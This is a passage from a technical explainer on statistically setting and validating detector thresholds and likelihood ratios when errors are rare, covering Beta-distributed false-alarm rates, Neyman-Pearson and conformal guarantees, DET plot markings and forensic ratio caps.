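We can see how this rate varies between calibration sets by replacing each score with its tail share, the share of all non-target trials that score at least as high. A non-target trial has a 10% chance of being in the top 10%, a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, and so on. If there are no ties, the *n* tail shares are therefore random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The highest score has the smallest tail share, so the threshold's true false-alarm rate is the *k*-th smallest of these numbers.

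For that number to be close to *x*, *k* − 1 of the others must be below *x* and *n* − *k* above it. Its probability density is therefore proportional to

*x*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *k*)

which is the Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution. Its mean is *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), and when *k* is a small part of *n*, its relative standard deviation is about 1 ÷ √*k*, the same as for an error count.

| Non-target trials | Rank of threshold, *k* | Relative standard deviation | Central 90% range of the true false-alarm rate |
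|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.054% to 0.157% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 18% | 0.072% to 0.132% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.084% to 0.117% |

The range for *k* = 30 is the same as the interval for a test that stops at its thirtieth false alarm, when that false alarm comes on trial 30,000, because in both cases the tester fixes the number of errors in advance.

In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) derive this distribution for a detector that checks whether an image came from a certified image generator. They set its threshold with 10,000 images from that generator. For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth highest score, and the true rate has a 95% range of 0.048% to 0.171%. For a target of 0.5%, the range is 0.371% to 0.647%, which is much narrower relative to the target. Their main results use a target of 1%, for which 100 calibration images are beyond the threshold.

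These ranges assume independent trials. If one person's voice appears in 20 of the 30 highest-scoring non-target trials, the threshold depends largely on that person, and the tester should use the effective error count instead of *k*. With an effective count of 10, the range for 30,000 trials would widen to the range in the first row.

Labelling mistakes also do more harm here than elsewhere in the data. If ten of the 30,000 trials are really targets under a second identification number, they will probably have the ten highest scores. The 30th highest score is then only the 20th highest among genuine non-targets, so the actual false-alarm rate will be about 0.067% and the detector will miss more targets than necessary.

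### Guaranteeing a ceiling

When a threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with *k* = 30 and 30,000 trials, the true rate is above 0.1% in 48% of calibration sets. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and picked the lowest threshold in each with a measured error rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

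Their solution takes its name from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis testing minimises one kind of error while capping the other. The tester chooses a ceiling α for the false-alarm rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The true rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than *k* calibration scores fall in the top α share of the non-target distribution. The number of scores that do so is binomial, so the probability of exceeding the ceiling is

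Σ C(*n*, *j*) × α^*j* × (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1

The tester uses the largest *k* for which this sum is at most δ. That *k* depends only on *n*, α and δ, so the tester can fix it before seeing any scores.

The table applies the method to a ceiling of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The last column assumes the bell-curve model of the running example, in which the detector misses 1% of targets when its false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%.

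| Non-target trials | Rank of threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Miss rate at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 1 | 0.033% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 1.7% |
| 30,000 | 21 | 0.070% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 84 | 0.084% | 1.1% |

A small calibration set can provide the same guarantee as a large one, but only with a stricter threshold that misses more targets. With 2,995 trials, the detector misses about twice as many targets as it would if the tester knew the right threshold.

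There is also a smallest usable sample. The strictest threshold the method can choose is the highest calibration score, and as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if that score cannot guarantee the ceiling, no lower score can. For *k* = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − α)^*n*, so the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

This is the calculation behind the Rule of 3. A 5% ceiling with 95% confidence requires 59 non-target trials. A 10% ceiling with 95% confidence requires 29, and a 5% ceiling with 90% confidence requires 45, although Tong and colleagues swap 29 and 45.

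The same method can cap the miss rate, with target trials in place of non-targets. Tong and colleagues apply it to data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded the start of a state-led mass killing, and they want to cap the rate of failing to predict these. They use half of the 60 to train the scores and the other 30 to set the threshold. The lowest ceiling on the miss rate that 30 cases can guarantee with 90% confidence is 7.4%. Tong and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 20% if political scientists want false alarms in at most 40% of the observations that did not precede a mass killing.

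The guarantee requires independent trials from the population on which the detector will be used. *VoteAlign* (2026) describes a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. It uses the method to keep false alarms rare and limits its claim to the population that supplied the calibration images. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends the idea to both kinds of error. It sets two thresholds and leaves the cases between them undecided, so it can cap both error rates among the decided cases.

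### What a conformal guarantee averages over

*Conformal prediction* attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction, large enough to include the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. It also ranks calibration scores, but its usual guarantee is weaker than the Neyman-Pearson one. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a classification method for classes of very unequal size, includes a short proof for thresholds. Suppose a new non-target score joins the *n* calibration scores. If the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so its chance of reaching the *k*-th highest calibration score is *k* ÷ (*n* + 1).

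For a goal of 0.1%, this proof needs only 999 non-target trials and a threshold at the highest score. With fewer trials, no finite threshold qualifies, so the detector has to reject everything. The Neyman-Pearson method needs 2,995 trials for the same goal because its guarantee is different. The conformal figure *k* ÷ (*n* + 1) is the mean of the Beta distribution, an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, but a laboratory usually has only one. With 999 trials, the true false-alarm rate is above 0.1% for 37% of calibration sets and above 0.3% for 5% of them.

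*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes this point in terms of coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer. The usual guarantee controls only mean coverage, while the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often an unlucky calibration set leads to low coverage. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues propose a guarantee for the single predictor that an engineer actually builds. They focus on models used in aircraft design, where some regions of an aircraft have very little data.

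*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two guarantees. Its detector looks for signals embedded in generated text, and its threshold is the highest of 512 calibration scores from examples without a signal. Averaged over possible calibration sets, the probability that a new example without a signal exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 513, or 0.19%. The paper warns that this is not a universal false-positive rate. For the one calibration set in use, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 0.58%, three times as high.

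*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes about 1,000 calibration points as enough for most purposes. This is reasonable for a goal of 90% coverage. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), which credits the Beta result to a 2012 paper by Vovk, calculates that about 96% of calibration sets of this size give a coverage between 88% and 92%. The error rate for those sets is between 8% and 12%, which is within a fifth of the 10% goal.

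But that precision comes from having about 100 errors, so the advice does not carry over to rarer errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α) ÷ (*n* + 2). For a small α, the relative spread of the error rate is therefore about 1 ÷ √(α*n*), where α*n* is the expected number of errors. With a target error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 points would contain only about one error, and matching the precision of the 90% example would take about 100,000 points.

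### From scores to likelihood ratios

A single threshold suits one operating point. If the prior or the costs may change, converting every score into a log-likelihood ratio is more useful, because the best threshold is then ln β for any application. Brümmer and de Villiers give two ways to learn this conversion, or *calibration map*, from labelled trials.

*Logistic regression* fits a straight line:

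log-likelihood ratio = *a* + *b* × score

It chooses *a* and *b* to minimise a penalty that grows when a target gets a low ratio or a non-target gets a high one. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never give a lower ratio. It sorts the trials by score and starts with each trial in a block of its own. Whenever a block has a larger share of targets than the next block up, it merges the two. Each final block then gets the ratio

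(targets in block ÷ all targets) ÷ (non-targets in block ÷ all non-targets)

Suppose ten trials, from lowest score to highest, are N N T N N T T N T T, where T is a target and N a non-target. The first T merges with the two Ns after it, and the next two Ts merge with the N after them. The ratios are then 0 for the two lowest trials, ½ for the next three, 2 for the next three and infinity for the top two. Brümmer (2010) observes in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech* that this amounts to counting labels in score bins, with the data determining the number and width of the bins.

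Isotonic regression therefore has the same difficulty with small counts as any other counting method. Suppose a block contains 60 of 3,000 targets and three of 30,000 non-targets. Its ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200, just high enough for the detector to accept the block when β is 199. One more non-target in the block would reduce the ratio to 150, and the detector would reject all 60 targets, adding two percentage points to the miss rate. The ratio is infinite above the highest non-target score, which no finite amount of data can justify, so a practical map needs to limit the ratio.

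Logistic regression gives finite ratios there, and a single trial usually affects it much less because all the trials contribute to the same two numbers. But it assumes that the correct map is a straight line, which is exactly right if target and non-target scores follow bell curves with the same spread. In a synthetic example by Brümmer and de Villiers, the targets have twice the spread of the non-targets and the correct map is a parabola, so any straight line will be wrong somewhere.

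The isotonic map is the best possible monotonic map on its own training data by every sensible measure, but Brümmer and de Villiers found that logistic regression usually did better on new data. Logistic regression is therefore the safer choice when errors are scarce, although its values at extreme scores depend more on the straight line it fits than on evidence.

### Thirty training errors at every operating point

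Brümmer and de Villiers apply a demanding form of the Rule of 30 to calibration data. They require the calibrated system to make at least 30 misses and at least 30 false alarms on its training data at every operating point of interest, and separately require the same on the test data.

The next table shows what this means for the detector in the running example, assuming its scores follow the bell-curve model and the threshold is the best one for each β.

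| β | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Non-target trials for 30 false alarms | Target trials for 30 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.087% | 1.1% | 34,000 | 2,700 |
| 99 | 0.019% | 3.1% | 160,000 | 960 |
| 199 | 0.011% | 4.2% | 260,000 | 720 |
| 999 | 0.0034% | 7.6% | 880,000 | 400 |

A map meant to cover the whole range needs 880,000 non-target trials because of its strictest operating point and 2,700 target trials because of its most lenient one. With 30,000 non-target trials, we expect one false alarm at a β of 999.

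The Beta distribution explains what 30 errors achieve for a threshold chosen by rank. The case for the rule in logistic regression is less precise. The line's two parameters can be estimated well from trials in the middle of the score range, and 30 errors at the extreme mainly help check whether the line still holds there. Brümmer and de Villiers again rely on their practical experience.

Some applications cannot be tested by counting errors. Brümmer gives the example of forensic DNA, which can single out one person among millions. Testing its likelihood ratios this way would take more data than anyone could collect, so experts have to judge the model that produces them.

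### Events in clinical validation

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they validate a *clinical prediction model*, which turns a patient's details into the probability of an outcome such as a blood clot. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large data set. They recommend a validation sample with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more.

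An *event* is a patient who has the outcome, so it corresponds to a target trial, not an error. A detector that misses 1% of targets should make about one miss in 100 events. The clinical advice can therefore be much weaker than the Rule of 30 for estimating a miss rate, although it looks stricter. It suits measures that use every patient's predicted probability, because correct predictions also contribute information to them.

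Researchers still use the fixed number. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a study of liver-cancer patients, required 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. About 25% of patients were likely to have pain severe enough to count as the outcome, so the study needed at least 400 patients.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found by simulation that even 200 events can be too few, mainly because the *calibration slope* is hard to estimate precisely. This slope is the *b* from a logistic regression on the model's own log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predictions are too extreme. For a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, the 95% interval for the slope had an average width of 0.46 with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. Reducing the width to 0.2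 took 531 events among 2,430 patients, but 85 events were enough for a reasonably precise measure of how well the model ranked patients.

An uncertain slope most affects extreme likelihood ratios. A width of 0.46 means the slope ranges from roughly 0.77 to 1.23. If *a* stays at zero, slopes in that range turn a ratio of 1,000 into anything from about 200 to about 4,900.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept the fixed numbers as a starting point but object that they ignore the model and the setting. For their example model, which predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, estimating the calibration slope required 949 patients, 408 of them with events. Estimating net benefit, which weighs the good and harm done by acting on the predictions, required only 16 events at a risk threshold of 10%. The number of events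 needed for the same model thus varied 25-fold with the quantity being estimated. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, extend these calculations to models that classify patients with a threshold.

This criticism matters less for Doddington's rule when the aim is to estimate one small error rate, because the relative precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on the number of errors. It applies fully to calibration maps, because the precision of a slope also depends on how widely the scores are spread, so neither 30 errors nor 100 events guarantees a precise slope.

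### Measuring errors on the data that set the threshold

When the threshold is the 30th highest of 30,000 non-target scores, the calibration set contains 30 false alarms by design. The measured rate is 0.1% whether the true rate is 0.07% or 0.13%, so counting these false alarms can't confirm that the true rate is 0.1%. The Beta range is still valid because its derivation accounts for how the tester chose the threshold. The misses are still informative if only non-target scores determined the threshold and the target trials weren't used to train the detector.

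When the tester picks the threshold with the best measured result, that result is biased in the classifier's favour. Suppose β is 999 and the tester places the threshold just above the highest of 30,000 non-target scores. The calibration set then shows no false alarms, so they add nothing to the measured cost. But the true false-alarm rate averages 1 in 30,001, which adds 0.033 to the normalised cost. Misses contribute about 0.10 under the bell-curve model, so the measured cost is about a quarter below the true cost.

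Isotonic regression looks perfectly calibrated when it is evaluated on its training data, however few errors it had to learn from. This is because, as Brümmer and de Villiers note, its loss on that data equals the lowest loss that any threshold could achieve, at every operating point.

Choosing the detector with the fewest test errors understates its error rate, just as choosing a threshold that way does. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions whose errors are independent and keeps the one that makes the fewest. If each version is expected to make ten errors, the chosen one will make about 5.5 on average, an understatement of 45%. The percentage understatement shrinks as the expected number of errors grows, but it does not disappear. The chosen version will average about 22 errors when 30 are expected, and about 85 when 100 are expected.

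A tester who has to choose a threshold and bound its error rate with the same data can account for the search by using a wider bound. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to trust an image classifier, computes bounds that hold for all its candidate thresholds at once with 95% confidence. The bound for the selected threshold is therefore valid, provided that the researchers fixed the model, the scores and the list of candidates before looking at the calibration labels. A simple way to construct such bounds is to divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each gets 0.05%, and the upper bound after no errors rises from 3 ÷ *N* to 7.6 ÷ *N*.

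A separate test set avoids the problem because it measures the error rate at the threshold in use, and the precision of that measurement depends only on the number of errors in the test set. Comparing the result with the original goal is harder, because chance affects both the set used to choose the threshold and the test set. If the tester sets a threshold at the 30th highest of 30,000 scores and tries it on 30,000 new non-target trials, the expected number of false alarms is 30, but the standard deviation is √60, or 7.7, instead of the 5.5 that chance in the test set alone would produce. Yao and Juarez use 10,000 images to set their threshold and another 10,000 to test it. For a goal of 0.1%, about nine in ten such tests will produce between 4 and 18 false alarms, so even a measured rate of 0.18% would be weak evidence that the detector or the images had changed.

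## Marking where a performance curve has too few errors

Test reports often plot a classifier's whole DET curve as well as its error rates at the chosen threshold. Towards each end of the curve, one kind of error becomes too rare to give a reliable estimate of its rate, but the line looks as solid there as in the middle. A tester can calculate where this happens and mark those points on the plot.

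### Dividing 30 by the number of trials

A test produces fewer than 30 misses where the miss rate is below 30 divided by the number of target trials, and fewer than 30 false alarms where the false-alarm rate is below 30 divided by the number of non-target trials. On a DET plot, the miss limit is a horizontal line and the false-alarm limit is a vertical line. The reliable part of the curve lies above the horizontal line and to the right of the vertical line.

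In the running example, the lines fall at a miss rate of 30 ÷ 3,000 = 1% and a false-alarm rate of 30 ÷ 30,000 = 0.1%. The detector's curve should pass through the point where they cross, which is its operating point. That should be the only reliable point on the curve, because a slightly lower threshold should give fewer than 30 misses and a slightly higher one fewer than 30 false alarms.

With more trials, the part of the curve with enough errors extends further in both directions. Under the bell-curve model, with twice as many trials of each kind, it would run from a false-alarm rate of 0.23% and a miss rate of 0.5% to a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 1.7%. With ten times as many, it would run from 1% false alarms and 0.1% misses to 0.01% false alarms and 4.5% misses. These limits are optimistic if the same people supply many of the trials.

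The two lines depend only on the number of trials, so they apply to every classifier in the same test. A better classifier's curve runs closer to the lower left corner, so less of it, or none, lies on the reliable side of both lines.

### The normalised Bayes error-rate plot

A DET curve doesn't show which of its points matters to a given user, who usually knows the prior and the costs rather than the error rates. Brümmer and de Villiers designed a second plot for this purpose, with the application on the horizontal axis. They first combine the prior and the two costs into an *effective prior*:

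effective prior = (prior × miss cost) ÷ (prior × miss cost + (1 − prior) × false-alarm cost)

An application with this prior and equal costs has the same best threshold as the original application and ranks classifiers in the same order. The effective prior equals 1 ÷ (1 + β), so it was 0.092 for NIST's 1999 settings and 0.001 for its 2010 settings.

Most effective priors of interest are close to zero, and a linear axis would squash them together. The plot therefore uses the natural logarithm of the odds, −ln β. NIST's 1999 setting falls at −2.3 and its 2010 setting at −6.9, so stricter applications are further left.

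The vertical axis shows the *normalised Bayes error rate*. With π for the effective prior, it is

(π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate) ÷ min(π, 1 − π)

The denominator is the error rate of a default system that ignores the evidence and always picks the more probable answer. Wherever the curve is above 1, the user would do better without the classifier. When π is below one half, the formula reduces to the miss rate plus β times the false-alarm rate, the normalised cost that NIST uses.

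The plot shows two curves for each classifier. For the *actual* curve, the evaluator treats the classifier's outputs as log-likelihood ratios and accepts trials that score at or above ln β. For the *minimum* curve, the evaluator uses the correct labels to pick the best threshold for each effective prior. The gap between the curves shows how much worse the classifier performs because of poor calibration. Brümmer shows an uncalibrated speaker detector, tested on about 100,000 trials, whose actual curve rises above 1 for log odds below about −2, which means that rejecting every trial would work better there.

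The last step is to add the two *DR30 points*. There are fewer than 30 false alarms to the left of one point and fewer than 30 misses to the right of the other. Both are on the minimum curve because the toolkit counts errors at the evaluator's best threshold.

In the running example, the two DR30 points should coincide at −2.07, where β is 7.9. NIST's 1999 setting is slightly to the left of that, with about 26 expected false alarms. The stricter of the 2024 settings, where β is 199, has about three.

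Using the best threshold keeps calibration from affecting the positions of the DR30 points, but the error counts behind the actual curve may be different. If all the log-likelihood ratios of the detector in the running example are too low by 2, the DR30 points stay at −2.07, but the expected number of false alarms at the threshold the detector would actually use there is 8 instead of 30. Anyone who relies on the actual curve should also check the counts at its own thresholds.

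Labelling mistakes can also make a DR30 point misleading. If 30 of the 30,000 non-target trials are really targets, a good detector will accept nearly all of them even at strict thresholds. The false-alarm count then stays close to 30 even when no genuine false alarms remain, and the DR30 point can move far to the left. Brümmer warns that nobody can accurately measure error rates below the rate of labelling mistakes, however many errors the test contains.

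### A miscalibrated system that appeared to win

Brümmer and de Villiers illustrate the plot with synthetic scores, for which they know the correct answer. Target scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Non-target scores follow one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true log-likelihood ratio of a score *s* is therefore

0.375*s*² + 0.75*s* − 1.82

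They compare the true ratio with deliberately miscalibrated versions, made by adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a constant. No system can have a lower expected cost than the true ratio, and on the plot it performs better than the miscalibrated versions almost everywhere, except to the left of the false-alarm DR30 point, where one of them appears to be better. Between the two DR30 points, the minimum curve almost coincides with the true ratio's curve, so it is a good approximation of the ideal when the true ratio is unknown.

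At the far right, every decision matches the default system's. The true log-likelihood ratio never falls below −2.19, so when the log odds exceed 2.19, no evidence is strong enough to reject a trial.

In the running example, a test can easily favour the worse system. When β is 999, one false alarm among 30,000 non-target trials adds 0.033 to the normalised cost. Suppose a rival system uses the same scores but its log-likelihood ratios are all too low by 1. Its effective threshold is stricter, so it misses 10.6% of targets instead of 7.6%, and its expected cost is 0.121, compared with 0.110 for the correctly calibrated system. Yet the rival appears better in about 38% of tests, because a single false alarm between the two thresholds counts only against the calibrated system and usually outweighs the rival's extra misses. At the DR30 points, where β is 7.9, a system with the same calibration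 error would appear better in fewer than one test in ten.

### Cut-offs, bands and printed counts

Some testers may prefer to cut the curve off at 30 errors instead of flagging the point. This prevents readers from trusting the ends of the curve, but exact 90% intervals for 30,000 non-target trials show that the uncertainty does not jump at 30 errors.

| False alarms | Observed rate | 90% interval | Lower and upper ends relative to the observed rate |
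|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.333% | 0.280% to 0.394% | −16%, +18% |
| 30 | 0.100% | 0.072% to 0.136% | −28%, +36% |
| 29 | 0.097% | 0.069% to 0.132% | −28%, +36% |
| 10 | 0.033% | 0.018% to 0.057% | −46%, +70% |
| 3 | 0.010% | 0.003% to 0.026% | −73%, +158% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.010% | – |

A hard cut-off at 30 false alarms treats 29 the same as none and 30 the same as 100. It also removes useful evidence, since a threshold with no false alarms in 30,000 trials still supports an upper bound of 0.01% on the false-alarm rate, which may be all a buyer needs. Misses are usually plentiful where false alarms are scarce. In the running example, a threshold one standard deviation above its starting value should produce 277 misses, enough for a precise miss rate, but a curve cut off at 30 false alarms would not show it.

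A *confidence box* shows the uncertainty at one operating point. Its width is the interval for the false-alarm rate, and its height is the one for the miss rate. If both are 90% intervals and the two counts are independent, the box contains both true rates only 81% of the time. A box with 90% confidence requires intervals of about 95% each.

A *confidence band* extends this along the curve, widening gradually as the number of errors falls. Poh, Martin and Bengio (2005), in *Performance Generalization in Biometric Authentication Using Joint User-Specific and Sample Bootstraps*, built such bands for 24 speaker recognisers from NIST's 2005 evaluation. They used 1,172 target trials and 11,992 non-target trials from 124 speaker models, so miss rates below 2.6% and false-alarm rates below 0.25% would have too few errors under the rule of 30.

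They use the two-level bootstrap and plot a new DET curve from each resample. They then take a point near the lower left corner of the plot and measure the distance to each curve in every direction. The band contains the middle 95% of the distances in each direction.

Poh and colleagues judged their bands by how much of a future curve they contained. On average, the bands contained more than 75% of a new curve based on eight times as many people. They call this encouraging, but it is well short of 95%. One likely reason is that the two-level bootstrap understates the uncertainty in false alarms.

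The R package documented in *Representation of DET Curve with Confidence Intervals* (García-Ródenas, Franco and colleagues, 2025) draws such bands if the user requests them, with 2,000 bootstrap samples by default. Its functions accept labels and scores but not speaker identities, so they cannot account for repeated speakers.

The package's first example simulates two classifiers on 500 target and 500 non-target trials. The better one has an expected equal error rate of about 5.5%, or 27 errors of each kind. No threshold is expected to give at least 30 of each, so a reader applying the rule strictly would discard the entire curve. A band would show that the middle of the curve is only slightly less certain than the rule requires.

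Bootstrap bands are least reliable at the ends of the curve, because every resampled curve has a false-alarm rate of zero above the highest observed non-target score. Exact intervals at each threshold don't have this problem.

A band made of separate 90% intervals contains the true curve at any one threshold 90% of the time, but it contains the whole curve less often. Neighbouring points also share most of their errors, because a false alarm at one threshold is also a false alarm at every lower threshold. If chance makes the curve too low at one point, it is probably too low nearby as well, so a smooth tail is not evidence that the tail is reliable.

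Error counts are the easiest marking to add, and they work well alongside flags and exact bands. Each rate is a count divided by a fixed number of trials, so a tester can label the sides of a DET plot opposite the rate axes with numbers of errors. In a test with 3,000 target trials, for example, a reader can then see that a miss rate of 0.1% means three misses, and can calculate any confidence interval from the count.

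### Summaries that keep the counts up

Researchers often reduce a curve to its *equal error rate* (EER), the error rate at the point where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. But a real test gives separate points, and usually none has exactly equal rates. Brümmer proposes taking the EER from the *convex hull*, the lower-left boundary formed by joining the outermost points with straight lines on a plot with ordinary axes.

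Suppose one corner of the hull has 9 misses in 3,000 trials (0.30%) and 108 false alarms in 30,000 (0.36%), and the next corner has 12 misses (0.40%) and 96 false alarms (0.32%). The miss and false alarm rates are equal, at 0.343%, three sevenths of the way along the line from the first corner to the second.

A point on this line corresponds to choosing at random between the two thresholds. Its cost is a weighted average of their costs, so it can't be below the lower of the two. The minimum cost on the hull is therefore no lower than the minimum among the observed points.

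The EER is also an upper bound on the overall error rate at the best threshold for any prior. At the threshold where both rates equal the EER, the overall error rate is the EER whatever the prior, and the best threshold for a particular prior does at least as well. Brümmer proves that the bound is tight on the hull, so for some prior even the best threshold has an error rate equal to the EER.

In the running example, the EER should be 0.34%, with about 101 false alarms but only 10 misses. The EER is nevertheless more precise than a miss rate based on ten misses. If a test produces too many misses by chance, the equal-rate threshold moves down, which cancels about half of the excess. Under the bell-curve model, the relative standard deviation of the EER is about

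½ × √(1/10 + 1/101)

or 17%, compared with 32% for ten misses alone.

The EER is of little use for a strict application, though. At an effective prior of 0.001, rejecting every trial gives an error rate of 0.1%, which is below the EER. A detector with a lower EER may also perform worse in such an application. Suppose a rival detector's target scores have half the spread of those in the running example, and its EER is 0.26%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0034%, the rival would miss 33% of targets, while the detector in the running example would miss 7.6%.

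Another summary uses the point where misses and false alarms are equal in number. Brümmer and de Villiers call it the *precision-recall break-even point*. Precision is the share of accepted trials that are targets, and recall is the share of targets that the classifier accepts. The two are equal at this point because the classifier accepts as many trials as there are targets.

Raising the threshold adds misses and removes false alarms, so the smaller of the two counts is largest where they meet. In the running example, they meet at 30. If they meet below 30, no best threshold gives at least 30 errors of each kind, and the two DR30 points have crossed. Brümmer and de Villiers report the result as a number of errors instead of a rate so that users notice when there are too few errors. The number may be fractional because it comes from the hull.

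The equal-count point suits comparisons of classifiers on the same trials, but it depends on the mix of trials in the test. With 60,000 non-target trials instead of 30,000, the same detector's counts would meet at about 40 errors, even though the detector would be no worse.

A user with a different operating point can fix another ratio between the two error rates. Brümmer and de Villiers suggest setting the false-alarm rate equal to the miss rate times the effective prior, to focus on applications near that prior. For a β of 199, the detector in the running example would then have a miss rate of about 3.4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.017%. That is only about five false alarms, so a summary closer to a strict application again has too few errors.

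Brümmer also uses a logarithmic cost that averages over all operating points, including those beyond the DR30 points. It limits the weight on extreme thresholds, where small error counts and labelling mistakes distort the results most. However, a single target trial with a likelihood ratio of zero still makes the cost infinite.

### Capping likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists face the same problem when they report a likelihood ratio to a court. A model can calculate a ratio of a billion from a few hundred comparisons, but that is too few to check whether such a ratio is correct. Some laboratories therefore cap the ratios they report.

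The simplest cap on a likelihood ratio comes from the amount of data. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data in mixtures* (2022) states that, on the most cautious view, the highest ratio the data support is roughly the number of independent data points under the alternative hypothesis. Its data support a maximum in the hundreds and a minimum of one divided by a number in the hundreds. The paper recommends reporting only the ratio's order of magnitude.

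Vergeer and colleagues (2016) developed a more exact method in *Numerical likelihood ratios output by LR systems are often based on extrapolation*. The documentation of the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module* includes their code for these *empirical lower and upper bounds*. To test a possible upper cap θ, the method adds one imaginary non-target trial with a ratio of exactly θ. If *k* of the *N* real non-target trials have ratios of at least θ, the normalised Bayes error rate becomes

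θ × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1) + share of target trials with ratios below θ

The upper bound is the highest θ for which this is below 1. For the lower bound, the method adds an imaginary target trial with a misleadingly low ratio and swaps the roles of the two kinds of trial.

A ratio of θ changes the decision only of someone whose β is θ or less. If one more misleading result would make that person better off ignoring the system, the data don't support a ratio that large. The upper bound is always less than *N* + 1 when the test contains *N* non-target trials, because the first term alone has to be below 1.

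For the running example, the bell-curve model gives an upper bound of about 24,000 if no real non-target trial has a ratio that high. The matching lower bound is about 1/2,700, because there are only 3,000 target trials. The institute's *lir.bounding* module moves ratios outside the bounds to the nearest bound and leaves the rest unchanged.

The original code is worth checking before reuse, because the printed version never removes an imaginary trial before moving to the next threshold. The extra trials accumulate and distort the lower bound. The institute's own function adds one trial on each side by default.

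The upper bound of 24,000 is far more permissive than the Rule of 30, which flags this test at a β of 7.9. The bound requires only that the system be better than nothing, while the rule requires a reasonably accurate error rate. A court could therefore hear a ratio of 20,000 from this system even though the test probably contained no false alarms at that level.

The choice of one imaginary trial is also open to question. When no real trial reaches θ, adding one amounts to assuming a false-alarm rate of about 1 ÷ *N*. But a system with that rate would produce no false alarms in 37% of tests, so 1 ÷ *N* is an upper bound with only 63% confidence. Adding three imaginary trials corresponds to the Rule of 3 and 95% confidence, and lowers the cap to about 8,500. The institute's function lets users choose how many to add.

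A single real trial can also have a large effect. If one non-target trial has a very high ratio, the cap falls from about 24,000 to about 12,500. That drop is reasonable if the trial is labelled correctly, but a labelling mistake can cause the same drop.

Caps also treat all ratios inside the bounds as equally sound. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, compare the empirical bounds with two other ways of moving ratios towards 1: a Bayesian calculation with uninformative priors, and logistic regression with a penalty that makes its results less extreme. These methods can adjust all the ratios gradually, without a sudden change at a limit.

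*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) gives a simple case in which a Bayesian calculation produces a limit by itself. Suppose a suspect and a trace share a genetic feature that appears in *n* of the *L* profiles in a database. Under the tutorial's assumptions, the likelihood ratio for the match is

(*L* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The naive ratio *L* ÷ *n* is infinite for a feature that no profile in the database has. The Bayesian ratio is *L* + 1, or 1,001 for a database of 1,000. If 100 of those profiles match, the two ratios nearly agree, at 10 for the naive and 9.9 for the Bayesian. The *L* + 1 limit applies to each feature separately, so the ratios for several independent features can multiply to a much larger total.

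Some forensic scientists object to reporting any bound. *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023) expresses sympathy for the view that an expert should report the best estimate of the ratio. The paper discusses confidence limits rather than caps. It points out that when the ratio is below 1, the lower limit gives the strongest support for excluding the suspect, so reporting it is the opposite of cautious. Empirical bounds avoid this problem because they always move a ratio towards 1.

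*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* (2016) argues that courts need to know how precise a ratio is, but concedes that an interval requires an arbitrary choice of level, such as 95% or 99%. The number of imaginary trials is equally arbitrary. The institute has since added another method of setting limits, by Alberink and colleagues, in its `lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds` module. A laboratory that reports a capped ratio should name the method and the number of trials it used, because the same evidence can have a different cap at another laboratory.

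## Estimating error rates too low to count

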